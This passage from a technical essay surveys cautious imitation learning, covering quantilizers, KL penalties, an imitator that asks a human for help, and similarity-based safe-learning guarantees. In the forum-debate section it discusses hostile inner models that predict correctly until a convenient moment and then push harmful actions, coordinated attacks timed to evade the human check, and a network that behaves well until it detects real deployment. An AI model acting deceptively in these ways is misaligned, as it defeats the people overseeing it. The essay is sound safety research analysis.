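The imitator's probabilities add up to only Z = 1 − θ, so the quantilizer should go down its ranking until it has collected a probability of q, and abstain with probability 1 − Z/q if it runs out of actions first. Having a human take over whenever it abstains adds at most the humans' ordinary expected cost. If a programmer instead rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, each can be up to 1/Z times the human's, and the bound becomes 1/(qZ).

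The table applies both methods to the example in which humans launch a maximizer once in a billion decisions. The agent is a 0.001-quantilizer, and the launch scores highest.

| Total probability, Z | Chance of abstaining without rescaling | Largest chance of a launch without rescaling | Largest chance of a launch with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 0% | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
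| 0.001 | 0% | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |

In the bottom row, rescaling makes the launch as likely as it was with the ordinary imitator. Z is smallest in unfamiliar situations, where the models disagree most, so rescaling removes the protection where designers need it most.

A quantilizer that fills its quota without asking also learns less than the imitator in Theorem 1, which asks with probability θ at every step. Designers could have the quantilizer ask with probability θ before it selects anything. The 1/q bound would still hold, because when the human chooses, the expected cost is no higher than the human's usual expected cost.

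If the imitator's probability p̂ for an action never exceeds the human's probability p at any step, the same holds for whole plans completed without help. A quantilizer that selects once among these unassisted plans therefore keeps the 1/q bound regardless of their length. But if the models disagree by 1% at every step, all unassisted 1,000-step plans together have a probability of only 0.00004. A 0.01-quantilizer would then find a complete plan about once in 230 attempts and abstain the rest of the time.

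Caution also makes the imitator less capable. If one plausible model doesn't predict a human's rare good ideas, the imitator excludes them along with the rare disasters. An imitator that assigned zero probability to every action would satisfy the inequality but never act.

The guarantee also holds only while the true policy stays among the kept models. With w at 10⁻³ and α at 10⁻⁵, there may be a 1% chance that the true policy drops out at some point, which is far greater than the one-in-a-million chance of a launch. Reducing that 1% to one in a million requires setting α to 10⁻⁹, which raises the limit on how many times the imitator asks the human by a factor of a trillion.

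### KL penalties with a cautious imitator

In their 2024 paper on KL penalties, Cohen and colleagues prove a matching result for reinforcement learning. An ordinary KL penalty misses one part of the agent's divergence from the humans, the average of log [p̂(a)/p(a)] over the agent's actions. When p̂(a) never exceeds p(a), this part can't be positive, so

KL(π‖p) ≤ KL(π‖p̂).

Any agent within a budget of 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the humans. If the humans never take a particular action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and no agent with a finite budget can take it.

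This also blocks the clerk who follows the rules until 2030 and then maximizes the score. Even if the program that switches is among the kept models, the imitator can't give the switching plan more probability than the real clerks would, as long as the true policy is also among them.

The drawback is that the budget may be too small for any agent that always acts. The imitator's probabilities add up to Z, so such an agent diverges from the imitator by at least −log Z. This minimum is 0.1 nats when Z is 0.9 and 11.5 nats when Z is 10⁻⁵. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act and, preferably, ask the human instead. Designers can give interrupted runs a score of zero to encourage the agent to act when its budget permits.

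The researchers couldn't test this imitator, but they suggest that a set of separately trained models might be a step toward a practical version. They are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the set covers every plausible explanation of the data.

### When the true human isn't on the list

The most demanding assumption is again realizability, that the list includes the true human policy. In theory, a list of all programs that run in a reasonable time would cover any human whom such a program can describe. A practical list would be much smaller. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that any computational model will differ from a real demonstrator. They think the method might still work if the closest model on the list gives bad events a low probability, but they don't prove it.

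If every candidate makes the same mistake, taking the lowest probability doesn't correct it. Suppose engineers train five networks on the 100,000 records from the maximizer example. The networks may all give a launch a probability of about 10⁻⁵, so taking the lowest of the five leaves R at 10,000. The method would need a plausible model that gives the launch a probability of 10⁻⁹ or less.

α is also hard to choose because it must be well below the weight of the true policy, and nobody knows which policy that is. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below that weight but offer no general way to estimate it. A developer who gets tired of answering questions can raise α to reduce them, but would have no direct way to tell when the true policy had been excluded.

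### The argument over hostile models

Cohen's AI Alignment Forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) presented the algorithm as a defense against inner optimizers. Suppose one candidate model predicts the human correctly until a convenient moment, then predicts a harmful action to get the imitator to take it. The true model disagrees at that moment, so the imitator doesn't take the harmful action unless the human might have taken it anyway. The hostile model can only prevent the imitator from taking an action or make it ask the human.

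The critics mostly disputed the number of questions. Christiano imagined N models of the human, one correct and the rest hostile, and a series of N important decisions. On one decision, all the hostile models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single hostile model disagrees with the rest. The imitator can't tell which decision is which, so it has to ask about all N. The number of questions therefore grows as 1/w, and Christiano thought w was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴).

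Cohen replied that this case was unrealistic early in training. If the imitator first observed a paragraph of his comment, at least half of the models that started with more weight than the correct model would fail to predict it. The number of higher-weighted models would fall quickly until all those left could predict the human. After that, the number of questions the imitator asked would depend on how much weight the hostile models had relative to the correct one.

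In a reply to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method that makes this dependence explicit. The method assumes that the human chooses between two actions and always does the same thing in the same situation. Let δ be a lower limit on the correct model's prior weight, and ε an upper limit on the hostile models' combined weight. The imitator takes an action if the models predicting it outweigh the others by more than ε, or if no surviving model predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks the human.

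At first, the surviving models have a combined weight far above ε. The imitator asks only when they are split almost evenly, so each answer eliminates about half of that weight. Later, each answer eliminates at least one model. The total number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at 0.001 and δ at one in a million, this is about 1,000 questions, whereas 1/δ is a million.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for such predictable humans, and expected a similar method to need about ε²/δ² questions for humans whose choices vary. But he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He argued that if models are a trillion bits long, the shortest hostile model could easily be 100 bits shorter than the shortest honest one.

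Cohen expected an honest model to be simpler than a hostile one, because a hostile model has to compute what the human would do and then determine when to predict something else. The first part alone would be an honest model. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether hostile models would spread out their attacks. If a billion of them attack at the same moment, one answer from the human eliminates them all. Cohen argued that no individual model benefits from choosing a less valuable moment to use up the human's patience. Christiano answered that if the human can't answer more than a billion questions, two billion competent hostile models should find at least one good opportunity to attack when the imitator probably won't ask.

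Christiano's objection depends on the human eventually refusing to answer. Cohen's algorithm doesn't limit how many questions it asks, so any attack triggers a question as long as the correct model is among those it keeps. But if ε/δ really is 2¹⁰⁰, this protection has no practical value, because humans would be making nearly all the decisions.

Evan Hubinger suggested that the hostile models could cooperate. They would all predict the human correctly until the correct model's weight fell so low that the imitator dropped it, then attack at once. Cohen answered that a small enough α prevents this, as Theorem 2 states. The defense therefore depends on choosing α correctly, and there is no warning if the choice is wrong.

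### From exact models to neural networks

Hubinger first objected that the algorithm assumed the problem away. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, explained that the Bayesian calculation represented the training process, not the trained model. He became more enthusiastic but still doubted that the work would transfer to neural networks, because ordinary training finds one model that fits the data rather than keeping track of all the plausible ones.

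Kosoy suggested training networks from different random starting points and checking how well they agree. Hubinger replied that networks trained the same way tend to behave similarly, and that larger networks seem to differ even less. If so, their agreement would become weaker evidence as the networks improved.

Kosoy also proposed training a network on artificial environments, rewarding correct predictions and giving a score of zero for asking. Engineers could then measure how often the network made a confident mistake. Hubinger objected that a hostile network might behave well until it saw a sign that it was in the real world, such as the solution to a code that nobody can yet break. Engineers couldn't include that solution in a test. Kosoy answered that a network trained only on artificial data, from a distribution broad enough to include the real world, couldn't tell whether it was in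 the real world. Hubinger doubted that such a network could compete with one trained on real data.

Engineers had already built simpler imitators that ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda review several that adapt DAgger, a method in which a human labels the situations the learner encounters.

- Zhang and Cho (2017) trained a second predictor to estimate the error of a learned driver. The driver asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold.
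- Menda and colleagues (2019), in EnsembleDAgger, give the human control when several imitators disagree enough, or when the imitator's action is too far from the human's.
- Hoque and colleagues (2021), in LazyDAgger, leave the human in control until the estimated error falls below a second, lower threshold. The human makes more decisions in total but gets interrupted less often.

In experiments, these methods needed few labels and limited losses. Every experiment used an environment that restarts after a failure, so the learner could try again. The methods' error estimates and measures of disagreement are also learned or chosen by hand, and they don't limit R.

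*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that is closer to the theory. It trains several small add-ons, called adapters, for one fixed language model. The adapters' predictions give a lower and an upper probability for each possible answer. If answer A has a probability between 50% and 70% and answer B between 20% and 40%, the system returns only A. If B's upper limit were 55%, it would return both. The method needs no threshold, so there is no α to choose.

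This rule picks out the best answer, while a quantilizer also needs accurate probabilities for low-ranked answers. The adapters also share one underlying model, so they may share its mistakes. If they all overestimate the probability of the same rare action, their disagreement won't reveal the error.

### Guarantees based on similarity

An agent can also ask whenever a situation is too different from any in which the human has already answered. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that either acts or asks a mentor at each step. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these chances is the probability of getting through the whole run safely. The agent never observes these chances. Its regret is the mentor's probability of a safe run minus its own.

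They assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance d apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L·d, where L is a constant.

They first prove that this assumption isn't enough. The proof divides the situations into many sections and decides independently for each one which of two actions is safe, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose L is 1 and an agent faces a million situations in 10,000 sections but can ask only 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections get no questions, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. Wrong actions carry an average risk of one in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of getting through safely is about one in 80,000. A mentor who knows the right actions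 would always be safe.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that isn't too complex. The algorithm learns which policies in the class agree with the mentor's answers. Before using a proposed action, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If it doesn't find one, it asks the mentor. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and checking for similarity limits how bad each mistake can be.

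With two possible actions, the regret after T steps is at most proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The expected number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both the regret and the fraction of steps on which the imitator asks a question therefore tend toward zero as T grows. The next table omits constants and logarithms, so it shows only how the number of dimensions affects the rates over a million steps.

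| Dimensions, n | Share of steps with a question | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 97% | 0.93 |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, but a much shorter description might capture everything relevant to safety. The algorithm doesn't need that description if it can reliably measure how unfamiliar a situation is.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also pursue rewards in a world where some actions are irreversible. In the paper's example of the difficulty, an agent must choose between two actions without knowing which leads to permanent high reward and which to permanent low reward. It cannot try both, so it needs outside information.

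Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier guarantees compared only the agent's and mentor's choices in the situations the agent had reached, so an agent that had ruined its prospects could still count as successful if it made the best of them. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both tend toward zero, even with infinitely many possible situations, although the total shortfall can keep growing.

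Both papers replace a Bayesian calculation over all plausible models with a measure of similarity, which is easier to compute. They still assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class. They also assume that the mentor always takes the same action in the same situation, and their algorithms learn that action rather than a probability for every alternative. The algorithms could help an engineer build a cautious imitator, but they don't supply the base distribution that a quantilizer needs.
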